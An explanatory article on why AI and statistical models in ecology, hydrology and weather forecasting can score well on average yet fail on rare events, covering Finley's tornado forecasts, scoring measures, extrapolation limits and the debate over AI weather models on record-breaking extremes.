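# Why AI models fail on rare cases in ecology and environmental science, and how to test for it

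## How a good average score can hide failure on rare cases

Ecologists, hydrologists and meteorologists use computer models to predict, for example, where a plant grows in unsurveyed areas, how high a river will be tomorrow, or how hot next week will be. They usually judge a model by an average score, a single figure for all test cases or classes together, such as the percentage of correct answers or the mean error. Endangered species, record floods and unprecedented heatwaves make up a small part of the test set, so a model can fail on nearly all of them and still have a good average score. Meteorologists were already arguing about this problem in 1884, and researchers today disagree about how often current models fail this way and why.

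### The models

A species distribution model predicts where a species occurs from records of sightings and from environmental conditions such as temperature, rainfall and soil. The records may be presence-only, meaning sightings alone, or presence-absence, meaning they also include places where surveyors looked for the species and did not find it. *FrogDeepSDM* (Padubidri, 2025) describes how ecologists moved from classical regression to random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, and then to deep neural networks. The networks capture more complex relationships but overfit easily when data are few. Data are plentiful overall, with more than 3.1 billion records in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, the largest database of sightings, as of June 2025 (*From Images to Insights*, 2025).

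Species classifiers identify the species in a photograph or sound recording. Conservation groups run them on images from camera traps, which take a picture when an animal passes, and on audio from recorders that volunteers leave out overnight. Some classifiers cover a very large number of species. BioCLIP, which *From Images to Insights* uses, was trained on a little over 10 million images in 454,103 classes of animals, plants and fungi, an average of roughly 22 images per class.

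River-flow models use rainfall, temperature and the characteristics of a catchment to forecast the water level or the volume of water passing a gauge. Some solve equations for how water moves through soil and channels, while others learn the relation between weather and flow from past measurements.

AI weather models are neural networks that learn from decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere changes. They are usually trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, which solves equations of motion and energy. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues note in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) that physics-based forecasting needs a supercomputer, while a trained AI model produces a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. Some AI weather models issue a deterministic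 forecast, a single value for each place and time. Others issue an ensemble forecast, a set of forecasts that together express the probability of each outcome.

The best-known example of a good average score alongside poor results on rare events also comes from weather forecasting. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three deterministic AI models with HRES, the leading physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Two of the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES at most lead times over all land temperatures in 2020. On the record-breaking temperatures alone, HRES had smaller errors than all three at almost every lead time. Wessel and colleagues dispute what this reversal means, and part of their objection follows from mathematics explained below.

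### Four kinds of rare case

People say "rare case" of at least four different things, and a model may cope with one of them and fail on another.

An extreme outcome, or tail event, is one far from the usual range, such as a flood or a heatwave. The cutoff is a choice, and Stephenson (2008), in *Definition, diagnosis, and origin of extreme weather and climate events*, notes that no universal definition exists. Stephenson, Garrett and Domingo (2025), in *Extreme weather*, list the thresholds in common use: an absolute value at which large impacts begin, such as 40°C; a value that only 5% of past records exceed; or the previous record. Events that cross these thresholds differ greatly in rarity. A day in the hottest 5% occurs about 18 times a year. Events above a fixed threshold can also become more common as the climate changes. At Heathrow airport, the average daily maximum rose by 1.4°C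 between 1960–1991 and 1992–2023, and the number of days above 25°C rose from 18.6 to 29.8 a year.

An unprecedented event is more extreme than anything in the record. Zhang and colleagues treat such events as a subset of extremes and argue that most tests miss them, because small samples lead researchers to use thresholds like the 95th percentile, which capture mostly moderate extremes. Whether an event is unprecedented depends on the place and the period considered. Zhang and colleagues used data from 1979 to 2017 to set a separate record for each grid cell and calendar month, and by that definition 2020 had 162,751 heat records. These include unusually mild January days as well as deadly July ones. A temperature that would break every record in Scotland may be ordinary on a summer afternoon in Spain, so global training data can contain thousands of examples of that temperature but none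 from Scotland.

An unusual input, or edge case, is a combination of conditions that seldom occurs in the model's training data. The outcome may still be ordinary. For example, a blurred night photograph of an animal half behind a branch is a hard input even if the animal is a cow. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026), a review of how models behave far from their training data, likewise treats predictors more extreme than any in the training sample and outcomes beyond the observed range as separate problems. In a river, one often occurs without the other. Record rain on parched ground may raise the water only modestly, while ordinary rain on a soaked catchment may cause a flood.

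A rare class is a category with few examples. Most collections of species data have a long tail, meaning that a few classes contain most of the data and a great many contain only a handful of examples each. In *StreetTree* (2026), a worldwide set of street-tree samples, the most common fifth of the species account for 97.7% of the data, while 3,333 species, about two in five, have ten samples or fewer. *Species richness variation in marine and terrestrial fauna across widespread, fragmented territories* examines marine records in which the grey reef shark has 4,428 entries, while 90% of species have 33 or fewer and 26% have one. Having few records doesn't necessarily mean that a species is rare, since divers are more likely to report sharks than snails.

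The distinctions matter because the kinds of rarity can combine. The North America Camera Trap Images collection holds 3.7 million pictures of 48 kinds of animal, and more than half of the pictures show domestic cows. In *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, Liu and Burghardt (2026) trained classifiers on it with several methods meant to help the rarer classes. The best one correctly named 99.40% of the test images and 99.22% of those from the long tail, so scarcity by itself did little visible harm. But a version that scored 99.34% on this collection scored 48%, 32% and 62% on three other camera-trap collections. The worst failures were on rare classes in these unfamiliar pictures, where every version's predictions for classes such as horse and wild turkey broke down. The 99% figures are probably too high, since near-identical frames from one burst of photographs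 may be in both the training and the test images.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began issuing experimental tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. For each district, he forecast whether conditions would be favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. In July he published the results for the first three months, which showed very high percentages of correct forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996), a history of the dispute that followed, pools the monthly figures into one table.

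| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley correctly forecast a tornado 28 times and no tornado 2,680 times, so 2,708 of his 2,803 forecasts (96.6%) were right. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could do better without looking at a weather map. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right on all 2,752 occasions without a tornado, or 98.2% of the time. This would have produced 51 errors instead of Finley's 95, but it would have missed every tornado.

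Gilbert argued that Finley had treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare and quiet spells very common. The remedy is to read the table by row and by column. Recall is the share of real cases that a model or forecaster finds. Finley forecast 28 of the 51 tornadoes, so his recall was 55%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. Of his 100 alarms, 28 were right and 72 were false, so his precision was 28%. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather and climate research centre, adds that he predicted tornadoes roughly twice as often as they occurred. The constant forecaster, who never predicts a tornado, has a recall of zero and an undefined precision, because there are no alarms to divide by.

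The false alarm ratio and the false alarm rate have similar names but measure different things. The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that are wrong, which was 72 of 100 in Finley's case. The false alarm rate is the share of occasions without an event that still had an alarm, which was 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%. When events are rare, a forecaster who reports only the rate can leave readers unaware that most of the alarms were wrong.

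Finley's monthly figures show how little the percentage correct reveals about precision. In March he issued 43 tornado forecasts and 6 verified, a precision of 14%. In the 8-hour forecasts for May, 8 out of 10 verified, a precision of 80%. The samples are small, but the difference in precision is large, while the percentage correct was 94.3% in March and 98.6% in May.

Finley's critics also looked for a better single score. Gilbert calculated that a forecaster issuing 100 alarms at random would hit about 1.8 tornadoes (100 × 51 ÷ 2,803). He subtracted these chance hits from both Finley's successes and the number of tornadoes forecast or observed, which gives Finley a score of 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false alarm rate from recall and got 0.523. The constant forecaster scores zero on both measures, as it should. Both corrections are reasonable, but they score the same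 forecasts very differently, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. Murphy notes that later researchers rediscovered these measures, some of them more than once.

Many models give a number instead of a yes or no. A species distribution model might rate the suitability of each square of a map from 0 to 1, and the user picks a cutoff above which a square counts as occupied. Lowering the cutoff finds more of the real sites but also produces more false alarms. The AUC ("area under the curve") doesn't require a cutoff. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen presence above a randomly chosen absence, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Finley's forecasts have only two levels, so many pairs tie, but the AUC can still be calculated and is about 0.76.

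The AUC compares one presence with one absence at a time, so it does not depend on how rare presences are. This makes it useful for comparing species, but it can mislead anyone who has to act on the alarms. Suppose Finley had forecast for ten times as many quiet occasions, with the same 51 tornadoes and the same false alarm rate. His recall would still be 55% and his AUC still 0.76, but his false alarms would number 720 and his precision would fall from 28% to under 4%. His percentage correct would rise to 97.3%.

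### Training on the average

Averages also enter before anyone tests the model. To train a model is to adjust its internal numbers until its average loss on the training data is as small as the method can make it. The loss is a penalty for one prediction, for instance the squared difference between the forecast and the observed value. With n training cases, inputs X and outcomes Y, a model f and a loss ℓ, training minimises

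(1/n) × [ ℓ(f(X₁), Y₁) + ℓ(f(X₂), Y₂) + … + ℓ(f(Xₙ), Yₙ) ].

Engelke and colleagues call this the empirical risk. Every case carries the same weight, 1/n, whatever its importance to people or wildlife.

A model that predicts the water level at a river gauge might err by 10 cm on each of 999 ordinary days and by 1 m on the one day of a flood. The ordinary days contribute 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 square metres to the total squared error and the flood contributes 1, so the flood makes up only about 9% of the total, although its error is ten times as large as on any other day. Predicting the flood as well as the ordinary days would lower the total by 0.99. Reducing the ordinary errors from 10 cm to 9.5 cm, with no change to the flood error, would lower it by 0.97. If the model is trained to minimize squared error, the two improvements therefore count almost equally, and the second is usually easier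 to learn because it has 999 examples.

The missed flood is also hard to notice in the root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error), which is 10.5 cm with the flood and 10 cm without it. The flood makes up 1% of the total absolute error.

A single rare case can still dominate a squared-error average if the miss is large enough, so training does not always ignore extremes. For example, a flood missed by 5 m would contribute 25 square metres, about 71% of the total.

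When a classifier's answers are scored only as right or wrong, every error counts the same, so failures on rare classes barely change the average. Liu and Burghardt limited each class to 100,000 images, which left 816,495. Their six rarest classes have fewer than 20 images each, together less than 0.015% of the total. A classifier that got all of those wrong and everything else right would have an accuracy above 99.98%. If each of the 48 classes counted equally, its score would be 87.5%. Even that score would rest on very little evidence about the six classes, because Liu and Burghardt kept a tenth of the images for testing, or about two test images at most for each of these classes.

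### Why squared error leads to the mean

A model can have all the information it needs about a rare event and still never forecast it, because a forecast given as a single number cannot show how likely the event is.

Let Y be tomorrow's river level, which is uncertain, and let x be the forecast. Write μ for the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes possible given what is known today. The error Y − x is the sum of Y − μ and μ − x. Squaring that sum and taking the expected value, written E, gives

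E[(Y − x)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + (μ − x)².

The cross term drops out because Y − μ is zero on average. The first term on the right is the variance of the river level, which doesn't depend on the forecast. The second term is smallest, at zero, when x = μ. The conditional mean is therefore the forecast with the smallest expected squared error, and training a model on squared error pushes its forecasts toward that mean.

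Now let the river have a 90% chance of standing at 1 m tomorrow and a 10% chance of standing at 5 m. The mean is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 m. Here is how that forecast compares with the two levels that can really occur:

| Forecast | Expected squared error (m²) | Expected absolute error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.4 m | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| 5 m | 14.40 | 3.60 |

Suppose a river has a 90% chance of being at 1 m and a 10% chance of flooding to 5 m. The best forecast under squared error is 1.4 m, a level the river will never reach. It is 40 cm too high on nine days in ten and 3.6 m too low on the tenth. Now suppose the authorities issue a warning whenever the forecast passes 3 m. If the probability of flood is p, the mean is 1 + 4p, which passes 3 m only when p is above one half. They therefore issue no warning at a 10% chance of flood, or even at 49%, even if the probability behind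 the forecast is exactly right. An ensemble forecast would keep the information, because at a 10% chance of flood, ten members in a hundred would show 5 m.

Minimizing absolute error instead leads to a forecast of the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. For this river the median is 1 m, so the forecast misses the flood entirely. Engelke and colleagues also describe a loss that targets a chosen quantile. At the 95% level it leads to a forecast of 5 m, which is right only one day in ten but helps someone decide where to park a caravan safely.

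*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) uses a simulation to show how badly a mismatch between forecast and score can mislead. Two forecasters predicted a volatile asset price that was usually small and occasionally very large. The statistician knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true conditional mean, while the pessimist always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had a much lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, with a forecast that ignored the data and was equivalent to predicting "no tornado" every day. Meteorologists usually use squared error. Gneiting found 63 papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review* that summarised forecasts by an average error, and 58 of them used squared error.

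This is the mathematics behind the objection to the finding that HRES beats AI models on record-breaking weather. Deterministic AI weather models generally train on squared error, so they estimate the conditional mean, which mutes extremes. HRES is a single physical simulation of what the atmosphere might do. In the river example, it could forecast 1 m or 5 m, but it would have no reason to forecast the mean of 1.4 m. Wessel and colleagues conclude that comparing the two confuses the type of forecast with its quality. Looking only at days that turned out extreme distorts the comparison further, because a forecaster who said 5 m every day would look perfect on flood days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. The AI models may still have other weaknesses on record-breaking weather, but a forecast that is too low in a heatwave is, on its own, poor evidence that the model failed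 to learn about heatwaves.

### Rare and important are different things

Rare cases are often the ones people care about, as in the examples so far. Stephenson points out that extreme weather, though generally rare at any one place, causes a disproportionate share of losses. But Ward's World's *Extreme Weather*, an encyclopaedia article for schools, distinguishes statistical extremes from physical ones: a rare event need not do any damage, and damaging events such as Caribbean hurricanes can come regularly in their season. An exceptionally still day, for example, is rare but affects few people other than sailors and wind farm owners. Counting how often cases occur therefore can't identify the important ones. Somebody has to decide how serious a miss or a false alarm would be.

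In the British Bat Survey, missing a rare bat's call does much more harm than raising a false alarm. Volunteers put out recorders, a program called BatDetect2 picks out the calls and proposes a species, and ecologists check the uncertain ones. The results feed into population trends and conservation assessments for Britain's bats. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology* that the survey sets its thresholds to favour sensitivity (recall) and relies on experts to filter out the mistakes. They give no figures for the harm from each kind of error, but the reasoning is probably that a false alarm takes only a few minutes of an ecologist's time, while a missed call may never reach an ecologist. Because the survey keeps only some of its audio, the missed call may also be impossible to recover later. If it came from the only site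 where anyone recorded the species, the survey's results will not show the species there.

In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 recordings contain the rare bat. With a strict threshold, the program finds 5 of them and raises 1 false alarm, so it makes 6 errors and its accuracy is 99.94%. With a loose threshold, it finds 9 and raises 90 false alarms, so it makes 91 errors and its accuracy is 99.09%. About nine in ten of its alarms are then wrong, but an ecologist could check them all in an afternoon. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick the strict threshold and miss half of the bat recordings to save that afternoon. How far to loosen the threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a bat compared with checking false alarms, which is discussed under [the point at which such a model is good enough to act on](#).

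## The view that models trained on the past cannot be relied on for unprecedented events

A model that learns only from past data has no examples of conditions beyond the range of those data. Some researchers conclude that nobody should rely on such a model alone for unprecedented events, however good its average score. Zhang and colleagues take this view of weather forecasting, arguing that AI models do badly on record-breaking heat, cold and wind because neural networks extrapolate poorly. A physics-based model has an advantage here because the equations of motion and energy still hold when the atmosphere enters a state nobody has observed. Ecologists have a similar worry about maps of where species will live in a warmer climate.

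### Record-breaking weather in 2018 and 2020

Zhang and colleagues used data from 1979–2017 to set each grid cell's monthly records because nearly all the AI models they examined had trained on those years. They did not update the records after 2017, because the models could not learn from later events. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica. The heat records include the Siberian heatwave of early 2020 and make up about one in 1,100 of the temperatures in the test.

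The three main AI models were GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei Cloud and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. The table compares their errors in 2020 with those of the physics-based HRES.

| | All cases on land | Record-breaking cases |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES at most lead times; Pangu-Weather did not | HRES beat all three on heat and cold at almost all lead times |
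| Wind speed | All three beat HRES at nearly all lead times | HRES beat all three at almost all lead times |

HRES's lead on records was largest in forecasts for the next few days and smaller beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018 for GraphCast and Pangu-Weather (there were no FuXi forecasts for that year). This matters because the Pacific was moving from La Niña to El Niño in 2018 and from El Niño to La Niña in 2020, and these phases strongly affect where temperature records fall. The result also held across seasons and most climate zones, although the main test contained few or no records in South America, Southeast Asia or Australia.

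The AI models also forecast too few records, so their recall was low. HRES forecast about the right number, but slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

### The soft cap

Every model had a fairly small bias across all cases in 2020. But when the weather broke records, the AI models generally forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and winds that were too weak for wind records. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. By contrast, HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant whatever the margin, and it only slightly underestimated heat and wind records.

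The straight line suggests that something caps the models' forecasts. If a model could never forecast a July temperature above the old local record of 35°C, it would be at least 1°C too low on a day of 36°C and at least 5°C too low on a day of 40°C. Its bias would grow by one degree for each degree above the record. The real models do sometimes forecast records, so Zhang and colleagues describe an implicit "soft" cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, notes that the 2021 heatwave in the north-western United States and Canada broke local records by up to 5°C.

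Zhang and colleagues attribute the cap to how the models work. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi contain no physical laws and do not require energy to balance. They essentially interpolate between weather patterns from 1979–2017, which works well when the new weather resembles the old. HRES calculates how the atmosphere will change from its current state, using equations that do not refer to past records.

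If the cap comes from the training data, models with the same training data should share it. Zhang and colleagues marked each forecast as above or below the record and found that the AI models' marks were positively correlated. They take this as a sign that the models err on the same events. If so, consulting several of them would give a forecaster little protection. But the correlation is weak evidence of shared errors, because two very accurate models would also agree with each other, both forecasting records when records occurred.

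### How different models extrapolate

A model's predictions outside its training range depend largely on how it is built. In an invented example, a river's flow in cubic metres per second equals the square of the day's rainfall in millimetres, divided by 100. The training data stop at 100 mm of rain, where the flow is 100 cubic metres per second.

| Rainfall | True flow | Decision tree | Clamped model | Network with piecewise-linear units |
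|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 150 mm | 225 | 90 | 100 | 195 |
| 200 mm | 400 | 90 | 100 | 290 |

A decision tree uses thresholds to sort cases into groups and predicts the average outcome of the training cases in each group. Here the top group covers 90–100 mm, with an average flow of about 90. Any heavier storm falls into the same group, so the tree still predicts about 90. A random forest averages many such trees, so its predictions also level off and can never exceed the highest flow in its training data.

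Clamping produces a similar flat line on purpose. The user tells the model to treat any condition beyond the training range as if it were at the edge of that range. Ecologists often do this with MaxEnt, a species distribution model that compares conditions at sightings with those at background points in the surrounding area. GBIF's *The Big Caveat*, a page of teaching material, describes clamping and a stricter option, truncating, which marks everything outside the range as unsuitable. It warns that clamping may make predictions too low. Predictions can also be too high. If a plant grows well at the hottest temperature in the data but dies two degrees above it, a clamped model will still rate the hotter site as suitable. In *The Relative Impacts of Climate and Land-Use Change*, which projects the ranges of US birds to 2075, clamping was one of two choices that reduced the effect of new conditions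 on the results.

Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. Together the units form a chain of straight pieces, the last of which continues forever. In the river example, the last piece has a slope of 1.9 between 90 and 100 mm, so the network predicts 100 + 50 × 1.9 = 195 at 150 mm. This is much closer to the true value than the tree's prediction, but the error grows as the true curve steepens.

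Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that this happens in a simplified case, a very wide network with two layers that trains on squared error. Let x₀ be a point far from the origin in the direction v. Moving a further distance h in that direction changes the prediction by

f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀) → βh,

where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope settles quickly, with a deviation that shrinks at least in proportion to one over the distance from the origin. In experiments with trained networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly straight as soon as they left the training range (R² above 0.99). The networks therefore failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root curves.

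The models did continue straight-line relationships correctly, provided that the training data covered every direction. When one input never varied in training, or took only positive values, they could get even a straight line wrong. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so that a camel in a meadow is a new combination of familiar features. A species distribution model has the same problem when a future climate combines familiar winters with familiar summers that occur together nowhere today.

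More data from the same range don't remove the problem. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with twelve ReLU units on points from a simple curve. Going from 5 points to 150 cut the error inside the training range from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the networks learned where to place the bends in their output. Beyond the last bend, the output was still a straight line. Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model can extrapolate only if its internal structure matches the process that generated the data. This claim is stronger than necessary to explain the weather results, but it would explain why a model that contains the right equations can forecast unprecedented conditions.

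*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks with tanh units, which have an upper and a lower limit, level off at a constant. A single GELU unit, a smooth relative of ReLU, flattens out on one side, but Rocha and colleagues found that networks with GELU units diverged on both sides of the training range.

These results make it plausible that AI weather models are unreliable outside their training range, but they do not imply a cap, because a straight line can overshoot as easily as it undershoots. In a talk in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues showed networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but behaved arbitrarily outside it, whereas the weather models erred mostly in one direction. The weather models are also much more complex than the networks in the proofs. GraphCast, for example, is a graph neural network, and Xu and colleagues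 found that such networks can extrapolate well when their structure already contains the right nonlinear steps. The one-sided bias therefore needs a more specific explanation. It may be a learned cap or, as Wessel and colleagues argue, it may come from training on squared error.

### Answers to expected objections

Zhang and colleagues answer the forecaster's dilemma partly by pointing out that all the models have errors of similar size when measured over all cases. A model that constantly exaggerated would do badly on that measure.

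The precision-recall curves are better evidence because they count false alarms as well as misses. A deterministic forecast gives only one combination of precision and recall, so Zhang and colleagues produced a curve by raising or lowering all of a model's forecasts by up to 1.5 times their usual variation at that place and in that month, recalculating both at each step. If GraphCast were too cautious by a constant amount, raising its forecasts would have removed the difference. HRES still had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall for heat, cold and wind, and it also did better than Pangu-Weather and FuXi. Earlier research had found GraphCast ahead of physics-based models on more moderate extremes, so the difference seems to appear only for the most extreme events.

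They also avoided the dilemma by selecting cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. They compared HRES with a version of GraphCast adapted for operational use, in cases where both models forecast a record, and HRES again had the smaller error. This check covers only one AI model and far fewer cases. It also leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast, so it cannot measure how serious those misses are.

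The objection about the conditional mean is harder to answer, but smoothing towards the mean cannot by itself explain why HRES had smaller errors on records. In the earlier river example, with a 10% chance of a flood at 5 m, the mean forecast of 1.4 m has a squared error of 12.96 on flood days. A simulation that shows 5 m one time in ten and 1 m otherwise, with no other knowledge of the river, does worse, with an average squared error of 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 on those days. HRES must therefore have had another advantage on the records. It may have had better information about the coming weather, or the AI models may have fallen short of the true conditional mean, as the soft cap implies. HRES may also tend towards hot forecasts, which would fit its slight excess of heat records at short lead times.

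The reference data could also have given HRES an advantage. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and scored HRES against the analysis from which it starts its own forecasts. This is standard practice, but they had picked the records from ERA5, and the HRES analysis was slightly less extreme on those occasions, so HRES may have had an easier target. They repeated the test with operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using the HRES analysis both to pick the records and to score every model. HRES still did better, even though this version of GraphCast had received extra training on HRES analyses from 2016–2021, which include the test year.

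The result also held under several other definitions of a record. HRES still performed best when a moving 31-day window replaced calendar months, which reduced the number of heat records to 90,471, and when only the largest exceedance in each cell and month counted. This last check removes repeated records from the same place, but a single heatwave can still break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells. The number of independent events is therefore much smaller than 162,751, and the confidence bands around the errors are probably too narrow.

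The study leaves out rainfall because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. Zhang and colleagues mention a case that doesn't fit a strict version of their view. GraphCast predicted the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because similar weather had occurred in other regions.

### Whether ensemble models share the problem

Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, told Tandon that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi belong to an "older generation" of AI weather models. Newer models issue ensemble forecasts and are trained on proper scores, which don't reward smoothing forecasts towards the mean. Zhang and colleagues accept this, but expect these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same ERA5 data. Engelke was more optimistic, telling Tandon that models which produce several possible futures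 are more likely to capture a record.

The expectation was untested when they published it. Wessel and colleagues have since tested two AI ensemble models on the record heat of 2022 and found them better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. This is strong evidence against the expectation for heat, though they did not test cold or wind.

Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) recommends running physics-based and AI models in parallel, since a forecast that is too low can delay or prevent a warning. This advice holds whether the bias comes from a cap on the model's predictions or from predicting the conditional mean, because in either case a public warning service that used GraphCast's single forecast without adjustment would warn too rarely.

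### Species in climates with no present equivalent

Ecologists extrapolate whenever they project a species' range into a climate that exists nowhere today, and a large part of a projection can depend on this extrapolation. *Climate-Change Projections of Habitat Suitability and Spatial Patterns* projects that, under very high emissions, one of the bamboos that giant pandas eat in China's Qionglai Mountains will gain 388 square kilometres of suitable land by the 2070s. About 97% of this gain is outside the range of the training data according to at least one of three climate models, though none of it is according to all three. *Ensemble Niche Modelling Projects Net Suitability Gain and Eastward Range Expansion* studies the Namaqua dove in Anatolia, where an average of 78% of the area is projected to have a climate with no present equivalent. The largest projected gains for the dove coincide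 with the highest shares of unfamiliar climate, so their size is much less certain than their direction.

Nobody can check these maps yet, but models can be tested against the past. In *Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections*, Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) ran models of five European tree species (beech, silver fir and three oaks) over the last 12,000 years and compared the results with fossil pollen. Five of the models, including MaxEnt, a random forest and boosted trees, were correlative, meaning they learn a statistical relation between a species' present range and the climate. Two others were process-based, the ecological counterpart of HRES. One calculates how frost and drought affect a tree's survival and reproduction, and the other calculates its growth from photosynthesis and water use.

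Process-based models usually take their settings from experiments and field measurements, so they might do better because they use different data. To test this, Van der Meersch and colleagues also fitted versions of both process-based models to the species' present ranges, as they had with the correlative models. They scored every model with the Sørensen index, which is twice the number of correct presences divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false presences and the missed presences. The index runs from 0 to 1 and does not count correct absences. They used a similar index to measure how much the past climate differed from that of the twentieth century, where 0 means the same climate and 1 means no overlap.

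All the models did worse as the climate became less familiar, but the correlative ones declined fastest. The slopes below come from a regression that normally works on a log-odds scale, so the last column shows roughly what a model scoring 0.5 would score if the climate difference grew by 0.1.

| Type of model | Slope (95% interval) | Score after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Correlative | −11.0 (−13.2 to −8.91) | 0.25 |
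| Process-based, fitted to present ranges | −6.07 (−8.62 to −3.55) | 0.35 |
| Process-based, set from measurements | −4.44 (−7.07 to −1.77) | 0.39 |

The fitted process-based models were more reliable than the correlative ones, even though both had much the same kind of data. This suggests that the biological equations account for the difference, as Zhang and colleagues claim for the physical equations in HRES.

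Both kinds of process-based model clearly outperformed the correlative models only in the least familiar climates, those before about 8,200 years ago. After that date, the correlative models did about as well. The greatest climate difference in the early period matches what Van der Meersch and colleagues expect by 2060 under intermediate emissions. For beech, the performance of all the models declined at a similar rate, but for the deciduous oaks, that of the correlative models declined much faster.

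The test has weaknesses. The past climate comes from a simulation, and the trees in each model spread from wherever that model placed them at the start, so an early mistake can affect thousands of years of results. Past climates may also have been too mild to show how well the models will perform in the future. According to *How will climate novelty influence ecological forecasts?* (2018), North America's climate late this century under high emissions will be at least about as unfamiliar as at any time in the last 21,000 years.

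Process-based models are not an option for most species. The two in this study have about 30 and 80 parameters, and Van der Meersch and colleagues could set them only because foresters and biologists have studied these trees in great detail. For a little-known plant with a dozen sightings, a correlative model may be the only kind anyone can build.

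## The view that reported failures come from the type of forecast and its scoring

Wessel and colleagues argue that HRES's smaller errors on record-breaking days do not reveal a weakness in deterministic AI models. They object to comparing the AI models' forecasts, which approximate a conditional mean, with HRES's single simulation. They also object to scoring forecasts only on days that turned out extreme, because even a perfect forecast of the mean scores poorly on those days. They propose comparing ensembles with ensembles, using scores that count every day.

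### Why a perfect forecast falls short on extremes

Suppose that July afternoons in a town average 25°C and that each day's departure from this average is the sum of two independent parts. A forecaster can predict the first part exactly, perhaps from an approaching mass of warm air, but knows nothing about the second, which might depend on when clouds clear. Each part follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3°C. The best mean forecast is 25°C plus the predictable part, because the unpredictable part averages zero.

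On the days that reached 35°C, the two parts add up to 10°C. Since they have the same distribution, each contributes 5°C on average. The perfect forecast therefore averages 30°C on these days, which is 5°C too low, although the forecaster has made no mistake.

| Temperature reached | Average of the perfect forecasts | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 31°C | 28°C | 3°C |
| 35°C | 30°C | 5°C |
| 39°C | 32°C | 7°C |

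The shortfall grows by half a degree for every degree of extra heat. It appears only when someone sorts the days by outcome. Across all days with a forecast of 30°C, the temperature averages exactly 30°C, so people who plan by the forecast will find no bias.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, give the general formula for normal distributions. If u is the unpredictable share of the variance and y is the day's departure from the average, then

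average forecast, given y = (1 − u) × y,

and the shortfall is u × y. In the town u is one half. If only a tenth of the variance were unpredictable, the shortfall on a 35°C day would be 1°C.

A perfect mean forecast with no cap would therefore produce the same straight line that Zhang and colleagues took as a sign of a soft cap. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves, without assuming normal distributions, that for any given forecast, raising the threshold for selecting outcomes never reduces this bias. Growing bias on records is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot extrapolate.

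The slope of the line is more informative. Under a hard cap, the shortfall would grow by one degree for each additional degree, while under perfect mean forecasting it would grow by u. For tomorrow's temperature u should be small, and for next week's it should be much larger. Smoothing should therefore harm AI models least in forecasts for the next few days. But HRES had its largest lead on records in those forecasts, which is hard to explain by smoothing alone.

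Selecting cases by their outcome can also make a bad forecaster look good. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1, where two thirds of the variance was unpredictable. A perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67, and a forecaster who always gave the long-run average had 0.99. An "extremist", who always added 2.5 to the perfect forecast, had 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lowest error, at 1.61, compared with 2.12 for the perfect forecaster and 4.30 for the constant one. When most of the variance was predictable, the perfect forecaster did best on the extremes too, so this problem matters most where forecasting is hard.

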